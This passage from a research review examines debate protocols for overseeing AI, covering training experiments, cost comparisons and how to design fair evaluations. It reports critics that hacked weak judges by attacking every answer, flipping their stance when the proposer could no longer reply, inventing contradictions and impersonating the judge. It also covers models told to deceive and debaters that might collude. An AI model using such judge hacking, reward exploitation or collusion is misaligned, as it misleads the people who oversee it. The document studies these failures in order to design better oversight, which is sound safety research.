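Gould and colleagues also checked whether debate helped only because it used more text. They let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal contained, then answer again without a critic. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on the formal proofs. For those proofs, a developer with a fixed token budget would do well to use it on the proposer.

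This control is one of the few in debate research to address cost directly, but it matches only the length of a single debate. With an unoptimized critic, each answer's score was averaged over all 50 critiques, which together contain far more text than the proposer's extra thinking. The control therefore shows that a longer answer is not enough on two of the three tasks, but it does not show that debate is the best use of the whole budget.

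In another test on the programming problems, the researchers let the judge reason before each verdict and took eight verdicts per debate. This improved the results without a critic, but critiques and rebuttals by the stronger model still helped more.

In real training, a model can learn tricks for fooling the judge that don't appear in the original model's answers, and a trick learned on one question can spread to others. Neither can happen with best-of-n, because it only selects from the original model's answers and treats each question separately.

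### Training with a weak judge

Wells and colleagues ran such training with Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic, on the harder questions of the MATH benchmark. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B. They compared four sources of reward:

- open consultancy, in which the judge saw only the proposer's solution;
- debate with one critique;
- debate with a critique, a rebuttal and a final statement by the critic;
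- RLVR, which checked the final answer against the known one.

They expected consultancy to produce the lowest accuracy and RLVR the highest. The proposer's accuracy rose in every run, and both forms of debate ended between consultancy and RLVR. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, the four runs no longer differed clearly, because this judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

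In the longer debates, the weak judge's verdicts got much worse after about 50 training steps, as the critic learned to attack every solution. The critic often called a solution correct in its first statement and then wrong in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. It had an incentive to do this because it was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution, and it always spoke last.

The proposer could keep improving because correct solutions were still more likely to be approved than wrong ones. Wells and colleagues suggested penalizing critics for attacks that the proposer can show are baseless, or having both sides submit their final statements at the same time, but they had not tested either change.

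The result is promising, but it doesn't establish how much debate helps. The published curves come from one random seed per protocol, and the researchers had put more effort into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that the model had already largely mastered these problems, which they think is why the team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens.

The budgets also differed, since the longer debate produces six pieces of text for each problem, counting private reasoning, and consultancy produces two. With the same amount of generated text, consultancy could have trained on about three times as many solutions. Each training step used 512 debates and cost about $2.50, so a run of 100 steps cost about $250. The best-of-n tree cost about twice that for a single question, although it used a much more expensive model.

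### A larger test on competition mathematics

Kenton and colleagues trained a more capable model, one of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on harder problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and solved 66.7 percent of the test problems on its own. The model being trained began slightly below that score but soon surpassed it.

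In the baseline, RLAIF, the judge read a solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In debate, it also read a critique. The judge gave eight independent verdicts each time, and the proposer's reward was the share in its favor. If six of the eight approved, the proposer received 0.75 and, in debate, the critic received 0.25. The team also trained a model with rewards based on the known correct answers (RLVR) to estimate how well a perfect judge would do.

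| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution (RLAIF) | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge also reads a critique (debate) | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Known correct answers (RLVR) | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The researchers summarize the result as the share of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR that debate closed:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

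This percentage is much less certain than it looks because both differences are small. It would fall to 24 percent if debate's true peak were one point lower. The RLVR figure also comes from a single run. The researchers estimate a 99.87 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. Still, a gain of about two points is plausible, and the four debate runs behaved similarly despite their different settings.

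### Why the plateau matters more than the peak

The researchers consider what happened after the peak more important. In the baseline, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Under debate, accuracy leveled off about 40 percent of the way through training and stayed there, and the judge remained much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

On tasks without an answer key, nobody can see when accuracy peaks, so a developer using the baseline would have to guess when to stop training. Accuracy would fall further the longer training continued past the peak. With debate, training for too long would do little harm, at least over the length of training that the team tested. This stability makes debate valuable even if its peak accuracy is only slightly higher than the baseline's.

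The team matched proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training to check whether the plateau came from the two players endlessly adapting to each other. Both improved early and then roughly held their level, with no sign of repeated cycles.

Some of the critic's objections were useful. In one problem, the proposer calculated a lower limit for a quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic pointed out in under 100 words that it could not, and the judge confirmed this and rejected the answer. In another case, the critic invented a contradiction in a correct solution, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

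The critic also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. It did this even when told to confirm correct solutions, because its reward depended only on the verdict. In their summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues accept that a critic may argue dishonestly, since users will see only the proposer's first answer. But they also describe critics that wrote in capitals about catastrophic flaws, which they consider judge hacking.

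### Word limits and rebuttals

In preliminary runs with no limit on the critic's visible text, such tactics made the proposer lose almost every debate whatever it answered, so it had nothing to learn from and its accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward when it exceeded them. The critic could still reason privately at any length.

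All three limits worked, although the critic sometimes dominated with 150 words. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit may also suppress good criticism. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless the designers restrict the players.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts worsened fastest without a critic, more slowly with a critique, and most slowly when the proposer could answer the critique. A proposer trained by the weakened judge with a critique and rebuttal was nearly as accurate as one trained by the standard judge with only a critique.

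The likely reason is that a judge unable to solve the problem has to rely on the debaters' statements. When it saw a critique but no rebuttal, the weakened judge often accepted invented quotations and false claims that the proposer had misread the question. A rebuttal let the proposer correct these. The rebuttals were often loud and accusatory, but with them the judge focused more on the mathematics. In preliminary runs, rebuttals did not help the standard judge, presumably because its verdicts were already reliable without them. This agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding about rebuttals on finished answers.

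However, each turn of the debate gets an equal share of the training batch, so adding a rebuttal cuts the share that trains the proposer's first answer from half to a third. In this experiment, the rebuttal had roughly the same effect as letting the judge reason for itself, and the study does not show which used fewer resources.

### Models told to deceive

The team also told the proposer to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes. Training overrode this instruction, and accuracy eventually peaked near the level of ordinary runs. In the baseline with the weakened judge, the proposer spent about the first 20 percent of training learning to ignore the instruction and then learned to exploit the judge, while debate stayed more accurate. With the weakened judge, debate reached a similar peak even when the team also told the critic to mislead, although the verdicts became less reliable.

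Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a model can abandon a prompt more easily than a goal it has learned. They also point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win. Two models that were already misaligned could instead cooperate to fool the judge, so they plan to begin debate training before a model is likely to do this.

### Whether the critic has to be trained

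The studies disagree about whether the critic needs training, which matters for cost because training it takes half of each batch. Gould and colleagues found no clear benefit from training it. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not learn gave results no better than the baseline, and they concluded that training the critic was essential.

The two findings are compatible. The proposer can learn during training to avoid the objections the critic raises most often, but it could not do so in the best-of-n experiment, where all its answers came from the same unchanged model.

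Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this directly in *RLAC*, where they trained models to write code. A critic proposed a test that a program might fail, and an external tool checked whether the test exposed an error. The share of tests that did so fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent with a fixed critic as the code-writing model adapted, but stayed above 39 percent when the critic kept learning. The final scores on the HumanEval programming benchmark were 93.3 percent with the trained critic and 92.1 percent with the fixed one. The falling detection rate is stronger evidence than this difference, which amounts to only two of the benchmark's 164 problems.

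Wu and colleagues reduced the number of fact checks needed in training by having a critic choose which claim to check. With the critic, Qwen3-8B reached 88.9 percent factual accuracy on eight-sentence biographies, using about 77,000 checks. Checking every fact took 439,000 checks and reached 86.7 percent. The critic earned no reward for false accusations, so it had little reason to make them. But this approach depends on a reliable checker. When Wu and colleagues replaced the checker's decisions with random ones, the trained model did worse than the original. The result is therefore more relevant to work that is laborious to check than to work that nobody can check.

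### The cost of the extra training

Debate training is slower mainly because its learning rate is a quarter of the usual one and only half of each batch trains the proposer. If only these two factors mattered, debate would need roughly 4 × 2 = 8 times as many steps as the baseline. This estimate is crude because training speed is not proportional to the learning rate, and the study reports only that debate took more steps.

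The additional steps probably add more computation than the critiques. Early in the baseline run, the judge's eight verdicts on one solution came to about 24,000 words. A 100-word critique and the private reasoning behind it may add only modestly to that, whereas every extra step repeats all of the computation. There is also the extra engineering, and when one model fills both roles, learning to criticize may interfere with learning to solve problems.

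Any training method can spread its cost over many answers, so debate should be compared with other uses of the same budget. Training the baseline for eight times as many steps would be a poor comparison, because its accuracy falls after the peak. The money would have to go toward a better source of reward for the baseline or a way to stop training before its accuracy falls.

### Cheaper remedies

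Kenton and colleagues tried two simpler changes to the baseline. In one, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. The team matched the total number of judgments, but the model learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge often preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. In the other, the model had to present its solution in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the format distracted the model from the mathematics. Allowing debates to end in a draw did not help either. These results show that the baseline is not trivial to improve, but the team did not test several of the most obvious alternatives.

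One option is to stop training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. With perfect timing, the baseline would reach its peak accuracy of 72.6 percent, so debate would keep only its two-point lead and lose the advantage the researchers value most. With 500 labeled problems, an accuracy of about 73 percent has a standard error of two points, which is precise enough to detect a large decline but not to find the exact peak. If each label takes an expert an hour at $60 an hour, the labels would cost $30,000, which is modest for a large training run.

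*EvalStop* (2026) describes a system that stops training when scores on a separate evaluation show that the model is exploiting its reward. In simulations, the model was in fact exploiting its reward in 98 percent of the runs that the system stopped, and the system reduced wasted computing by 22 percent where such training made up most of the work. Nobody has yet compared early stopping with debate at equal cost. Early stopping requires someone who can label the test problems, and a stopping point that suits mathematics may not suit other work.

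Another option is to use a stronger judge. When Wells and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter judge with Qwen3-30B-A3B, debate lost its clear lead over consultancy. That judge uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it need not cost more to run. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a much larger model graded models trained by small judges. Those trained by a judge that reasoned before scoring reached a higher peak than those trained by one that did not, and then declined less, though they still declined. This fits the view of Kenton and colleagues that strong optimization will eventually find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. A better judge may therefore delay the problem long enough for a particular training run without solving it in general.

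The judge can also learn during training. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained a judge on correct answers while the debaters trained to persuade it. The questions were about stories that the judge could not read, and neither debater saw the other's argument. The judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent in 50 steps, while a judge trained without the arguments stayed near 67 percent. This showed that a judge can learn to use arguments better, but the experiment did not test whether training the judge works better than adding a critic. In the experiment with image cells, debate's advantage over a single adviser disappeared once the judge learned from correct labels.

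Kenton and colleagues have indirect evidence that this could work on their problems. They used correct answers to train the critic's model to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. It improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for convincing the fixed judge of the truth. Where labels exist, training the stronger model as the judge may therefore be more efficient than teaching it to persuade a weaker one. The danger is that the overseer would then have to trust the stronger model.

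Updating the judge does not guarantee safety either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that doing so reduces the problems of a fixed judge but warns that the model and judge may converge on new tricks that are harder to detect.

A more limited update adds rules against tricks as they appear. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a separate language model looks for suspicious patterns in the answers that training is reinforcing and writes rules against them. A judge then penalizes later answers that match those patterns. The most common trick in the mathematics baseline was to impersonate the judge or the opponent, and a rule of this kind could probably detect it. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep up better as models improve, because the critic improves along with the proposer. They did not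 test debate against a judge with evolving rules, and a natural next experiment would be to compare the two at equal cost.

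## How to design a fair comparison

The choice of baseline can decide the outcome of an experiment. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies of systems in which several model agents work together. In 123 comparisons, the system had beaten a single answer from one model, but it kept its lead in only 70 of them against a baseline that drew several samples. By one estimate, only 15 of the 53 leads that disappeared had been clearly larger than chance would explain, so many of the original results were doubtful even against the single-answer baseline.

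### Start from the use

A team should first decide what the protocol is for, because that determines what to measure and which costs to count.

| Use | Main result | Costs that count |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling answers | How many right and how many wrong answers the judge accepts | Model text and judge time for each verdict |
| Training a model | The proposer's accuracy on new questions throughout training | The whole training run, including any extra steps |
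| Helping a person decide | Accuracy of the person's final decisions | The person's minutes and the wait |

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recommends separating the cost of evaluating a method from the cost of using it. For example, Gould and colleagues built an expensive tree of debates, but a developer who trained with debate would not need one.

### A ladder of baselines

Each simple method tests a different explanation for a protocol's gain. In rough order of cost, they are:

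| Baseline | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | The judge did not need help |
| Judge with more thinking | The judge needed only more time |
| Majority vote over the judge's verdicts | The gain came from averaging out random errors |
| Deference | The judge added nothing to the stronger model's answer |
| One critique | The replies added nothing |
| Open consultancy | One adviser was enough |
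| Double consultancy | Two cases helped, but the exchange did not |
| One stronger judge | The money would have been better spent on the judge |

This order assumes that deferring to the stronger model includes the work of generating its answer. If the task is to check an answer that already exists, deferring takes no extra work. The critic's own verdict also belongs on the ladder, because judges in the code and puzzle experiments were about as accurate as the critic whose critiques they read.

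More reasoning does not always make a baseline stronger. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested four models at lower and higher levels of reasoning effort. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher level gave equal or lower accuracy. A team should therefore try several limits on the judge's reasoning and pick the best one using questions that are not in the final comparison.

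Some baselines take almost no extra work because the protocol already produces them. A team can get the one-critique baseline by cutting off a debate transcript after the critique and asking the judge for another verdict. In multi-agent debate, a program can pick the most common opening answer. On a set of exam questions, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that this would have saved 78 percent of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, a difference well within chance. A shortened transcript isn't a perfect substitute for running the baseline separately, though, because a critic may write differently if it knows that the proposer will reply.

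### Matching budgets

*PACE* offers a simple rule for unequal budgets. A team can claim that a protocol is better only if the baseline spent at least as much. It can rule out a gain if the baseline did as well while spending no more. The vote in the experiments by Choi and colleagues was persuasive because it used only the debaters' opening answers, so it spent no more than the debate did. The team should also name the resource it will match before it sees any results.

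Counting answers understates the cost of a multi-agent debate, because the agents also read. With K agents and T rounds, the number of independent answers that would use the same number of tokens is

k = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

If the model writes half of a single sample's tokens and reads the other half, and each agent reads only the previous round, five agents debating for three rounds use as many tokens as 35 independent answers, even though they write only 15. For a judged debate, logging every token, including private reasoning, is easier than calculating the total this way.

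Which method wins can depend on which resource is counted. In this invented example, a person gives the final verdict after receiving one of three kinds of help, and each method gets just enough resources to reach 85 percent accuracy. Tokens cost $1 per million for the cheap model and $10 per million for the strong one.

| Help for the person | Model calls | Tokens | Model cost | Human minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
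| 25 votes from a cheap model | 25 | 15,000 | 1.5 cents | 5 |
| One critique after long reasoning | 1 | 8,000 | 8 cents | 4 |
| Short debate | 6 | 12,000 | 12 cents | 2 |

Only the critique would reach 85 percent under a limit of five calls or 10,000 tokens. Only the vote would reach it under a limit of five cents, and only the debate would reach it under a limit of three minutes. If the person's time costs a dollar a minute, the debate has the lowest total cost, at $2.12.

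Results can depend on whether a comparison counts tokens or dollars. Kapoor and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.1 on the frontier of accuracy and tokens for three of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier of accuracy and dollars for only one. Prices also change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell 80 percent after its release. A report should therefore give token counts as well as prices, so readers can recalculate costs later.

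A test at a single budget can also mislead. *Think More or Read More?* compares debate with voting at six token budgets. Debate scored 0.4 points lower than voting at 6,000 tokens and 0.67 points higher at 16,000, but every difference was smaller than its margin of error. A team that tried only one budget could have reported a small win for either method.

A fairer comparison runs each method at several budgets and plots its accuracy against cost as a curve. As *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, a method can win by being more accurate on the same budget or by reaching the same accuracy on a smaller one, and curves show both. The curves also need error bars. Across seven benchmarks, *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* found that 27 of 35 steps along the cost-accuracy frontier were too small to distinguish from chance.

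### Prompts, labels and tasks

The team should revise each method's prompts the same number of times, using questions left out of the final test. Otherwise the result may partly reflect uneven effort, as in the training runs by Wells and colleagues.

Searching many designs for the best one can also produce a false gain. In a *PACE* simulation of 20 designs with no real advantage, picking the best one without accounting for the search produced a false gain 24.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent when the procedure accounted for it. A team can make the search less expensive by trying many settings on a few questions, dropping the weaker ones and testing the rest on more. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, this approach met the selection target on a software benchmark with 6.6 percent of the spending needed to test every candidate in full.

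Wrong labels shrink the measured difference between methods. If a random fraction e of the labels is wrong, a true gain of Δ appears as (1 − 2e) × Δ. With 5 percent of the labels wrong, a 10-point gain appears as 9 points, and a perfect judge scores only 95 percent. Errors that models share with the labels are worse, because they can favor one method over another. Elasky and colleagues abandoned BigCodeBench, APPS and Omni-Math because too many labels were wrong, and they corrected the labels of another mathematics dataset before using it.

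They also dropped four benchmarks, including ZebraLogic and HumanEval+, that their models had already mastered. If the models already answer every question correctly, no method can show an advantage. Ferreira and colleagues saw this on arithmetic, where giving the debaters personas did not change accuracy at all in 49 of 69 comparisons. The useful questions for testing oversight are those that the stronger model sometimes gets wrong and whose errors the judge often misses.

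Scoring programs can favor one method too. Debaters quote each other, so a program that takes the first answer it finds may record an opponent's answer. Ferreira and colleagues used the last answer instead. Reading a sample of transcripts can reveal such problems before publication. Kapoor and colleagues found in logs that an agent supplied with one benchmark had test examples in its prompt, and they excluded that agent's results.

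### Training the judge

Most judge models have had little training in assessing debates, so a team can train a separate judge for each method on the same number of labeled examples. It should also report results with judges without this training, since debate did better in the experiment with image cells only when the judge was fixed.

The judge has to learn the right task. In an abandoned version of that experiment, the judge learned to assess whether the adviser's claim was correct instead of classifying the image itself. In 10 of 13 cases, the advisers' accuracy fell to about 10 percent, which is chance level for ten classes.

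### Keeping the text but removing the exchange

A protocol may help only because it adds text or prompts a second look. To test for this, a team needs a control with a similar amount of text but no useful exchange, such as the unrelated reasoning and shuffled evidence used in earlier experiments.

One of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests shows how much such a control can change the interpretation. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B chose among four candidates. All five saw the same four criteria, which favored a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six other criteria, which favored the right one. Debate chose the right candidate 18.2 percent of the time, and a vote over five answers did so 7.7 percent of the time. A vote over 30 answers used about as many tokens as the debate but was right only 1.0 percent of the time.

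Debate's lead over voting was no evidence that the agents had used each other's information. When they received messages about other questions instead of the one they were answering, they were right 24.8 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. A single copy that saw all the criteria was right 92.5 percent of the time.

For a judged debate, the team could show the judge a critique of a different answer, or rebuttals from another debate, matched in length to the original text. Bertalanič and Fortuna warn that reasoning about an unrelated problem may still contain a useful method or format, so this control is not completely neutral.

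### How many questions to use

When two methods judge the same questions, only those that exactly one method gets right help to show which is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains. The number of questions needed therefore depends on how often this happens. The standard formula, which Kotawala sets out in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), can be written as

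N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

Here d is the share of questions that exactly one method gets right, and δ is the difference in accuracy. The two constants give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 threshold.

Suppose d, the share of questions that only one method gets right, is 20 percent. If the methods' accuracy differs by 10 points, one method is right alone on 15 percent of the questions and the other on 5 percent, and the team needs 7.85 × 0.19 / 0.01, or about 150 questions. If the difference is two points, the shares are 11 and 9 percent, and the team needs 7.85 × 0.1996 / 0.0004, or about 3,900 questions. At five minutes per human verdict, testing both methods would take 25 hours in the first case and 650 in the second.

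At the same rate of disagreement, the 120 puzzles used by Elasky and colleagues could reliably detect a difference of about 11 points, and their 976 programming problems could detect a difference of about four points. Comparing closely related methods takes fewer questions. If a critique and a full debate lead to different verdicts only 3 percent of the time, about 580 questions are enough to detect a two-point difference.

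Several common mistakes make a test look more precise than it is:

- Some widely used calculators give a figure for two independent groups. Kotawala shows that a common way of adapting this figure to paired verdicts halves the required number, from 1,028 to 515 in one example.
- Questions about the same passage are not independent. Miller found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that accounting for this can triple the standard error, which is like having a ninth as many questions.
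- Repeated answers to one question do not count as new questions, although they do reduce noise. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, drawing ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.
- Each additional comparison is another chance of a false result. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalyzed a published ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbors were not significant after correcting for all 36 possible comparisons.

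Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. Card, Henderson and colleagues explain in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) that when a test is too small, the results that reach statistical significance are mostly overestimates.

Failing to find a difference does not show that two methods are equal. In the exam-question experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the 95 percent interval for debate's lead over voting ran from −6.5 to +3.5 points, so it ruled out only gains larger than 3.5 points. To show that a protocol's gain is too small to justify its cost, a team should use the break-even rule to set the smallest worthwhile gain in advance, then check that the whole interval lies below it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Running one protocol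 twice and comparing the results would likewise show how large a difference noise alone can produce.

### The objection from honest models

Even a well-matched comparison may miss the situations that oversight protocols are meant for, because most tests use honest models and answers that a program can check. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues raised this objection about judge accuracy, but it applies to cost comparisons too, since a developer could choose a cheap method that fails as soon as a model lies. This is the strongest argument against judging protocols by their cost on ordinary benchmarks.

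Honest models seldom produce the misleading arguments that a fair comparison needs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer every time when researchers told it what that was. A team can prompt or train some models to mislead, then test every method on them without telling the judge which models are honest. The team can then work out how common lying has to be before a protocol is worth using.

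Suppose a critic's own verdict is right 90 percent of the time when the critic is honest and 10 percent when it lies. With a debate, the judge is right 88 percent of the time when the critic is honest and 60 percent when it lies. If the critic lies in a share s of cases, debate is more accurate when

0.88 × (1 − s) + 0.60 × s > 0.90 × (1 − s) + 0.10 × s

This holds when s is greater than about 4 percent. Someone who doesn't know how often a model lies can still judge whether 4 percent is plausible. This figure is based on the assumption that both kinds of error are equally harmful and that the two methods cost the same.

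A fair comparison depends on how well the models lie. Models trained to deceive the particular judge are a better test than models prompted to mislead, which may lie clumsily or, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, learn to ignore the prompt. Researchers should report the worst results as well as the average.

The reliance on checkable tasks is harder to fix. Researchers can hide the answer key, keep the judge from running programs, and ask experts to grade a smaller set of open-ended work. But the experts must still be able to recognize a good answer, so researchers can only assume that the results apply to work nobody can grade.

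### Reporting which models were tested

A recent paper's results can already be outdated if it tested an older model. The main experiment in *PACE*, published in November 2026, used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and its author warns that the findings may not hold for the most advanced models. Small models can still be useful for studying a protocol because they make enough mistakes for differences to appear.

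A report's summary should name the exact models and versions tested and give the dates of the tests. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice. The report should also give the score of the best current public model, working alone, on the same questions. If that model now solves nearly all of them, the experiment no longer shows whether the protocol is worth paying for on those tasks, although it may still help explain how the protocol works.

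### A specimen design

The following design tests whether debate is a better way to label programs than simpler methods that cost the same.

| Part of the design | Choice |
|---|---|
| Use | Deciding which of a stronger model's programs to accept |
| Problems | 1,200 for the final test and 300 for practice, with hidden tests that programmers have checked on a sample |
| Programs | One for each problem, half of them right and half wrong |
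| Models | A leading public model as proposer and critic, and a weaker downloadable model from another family as judge |
| Methods | Debate with two rounds of replies, every baseline on the ladder, and the critic's own verdict |
| Budgets | 2, 6, 18 and 54 cents per verdict, including private reasoning |
| Preparation | Five prompt revisions per method, using only the practice problems |
| Controls | Rebuttals from debates about other programs, and a second run of the same debate |
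| Measures | Accuracy, the two error rates, tokens, cost and waiting time |
| Published record | All transcripts, model versions, test dates and prices, and the score of the best public model on the problems |

The judge is a downloadable model, so that no provider can change it during the experiment. Half the programs are correct, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy. Each method uses a larger budget in whatever way worked best on the practice problems, such as collecting more critiques with a verdict on each or running several separate debates.

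The team runs everything under three conditions:

1. The proposer and critic both try to help the judge reach the right verdict.
2. The two compete. The proposer deliberately hides a flaw in each wrong program and defends every program, while the critic tries to get every program rejected.
3. The two collude, with the critic supporting the wrong programs.

The two main comparisons set debate against the baseline that did best on the practice problems at 18 cents, one under the helpful condition and one under the competitive condition. To allow for two comparisons, the team lowers the significance threshold for each from 0.05 to 0.025. If exactly one of the two methods is right on 20 percent of the problems, detecting a four-point difference at that threshold takes about 1,180 problems, so the test has 1,200. Seven of the methods can use larger budgets, so the final test costs at most about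 $20,000, not counting the controls and practice runs.

The interval around each result would extend about 2.9 points in either direction. Debate wins a comparison if the whole interval is above zero. If the whole interval is below four points, the team can rule out a four-point gain. If the interval ran from −1 to 5 points, the team could draw neither conclusion and would need more problems.

Suppose debate is one point less accurate than the baseline when the models are helpful and nine points more accurate when they compete. Debate is then the better choice if the models compete in more than a tenth of cases. The collusion results show how much of the nine-point gain would remain if the critic stopped opposing the proposer.
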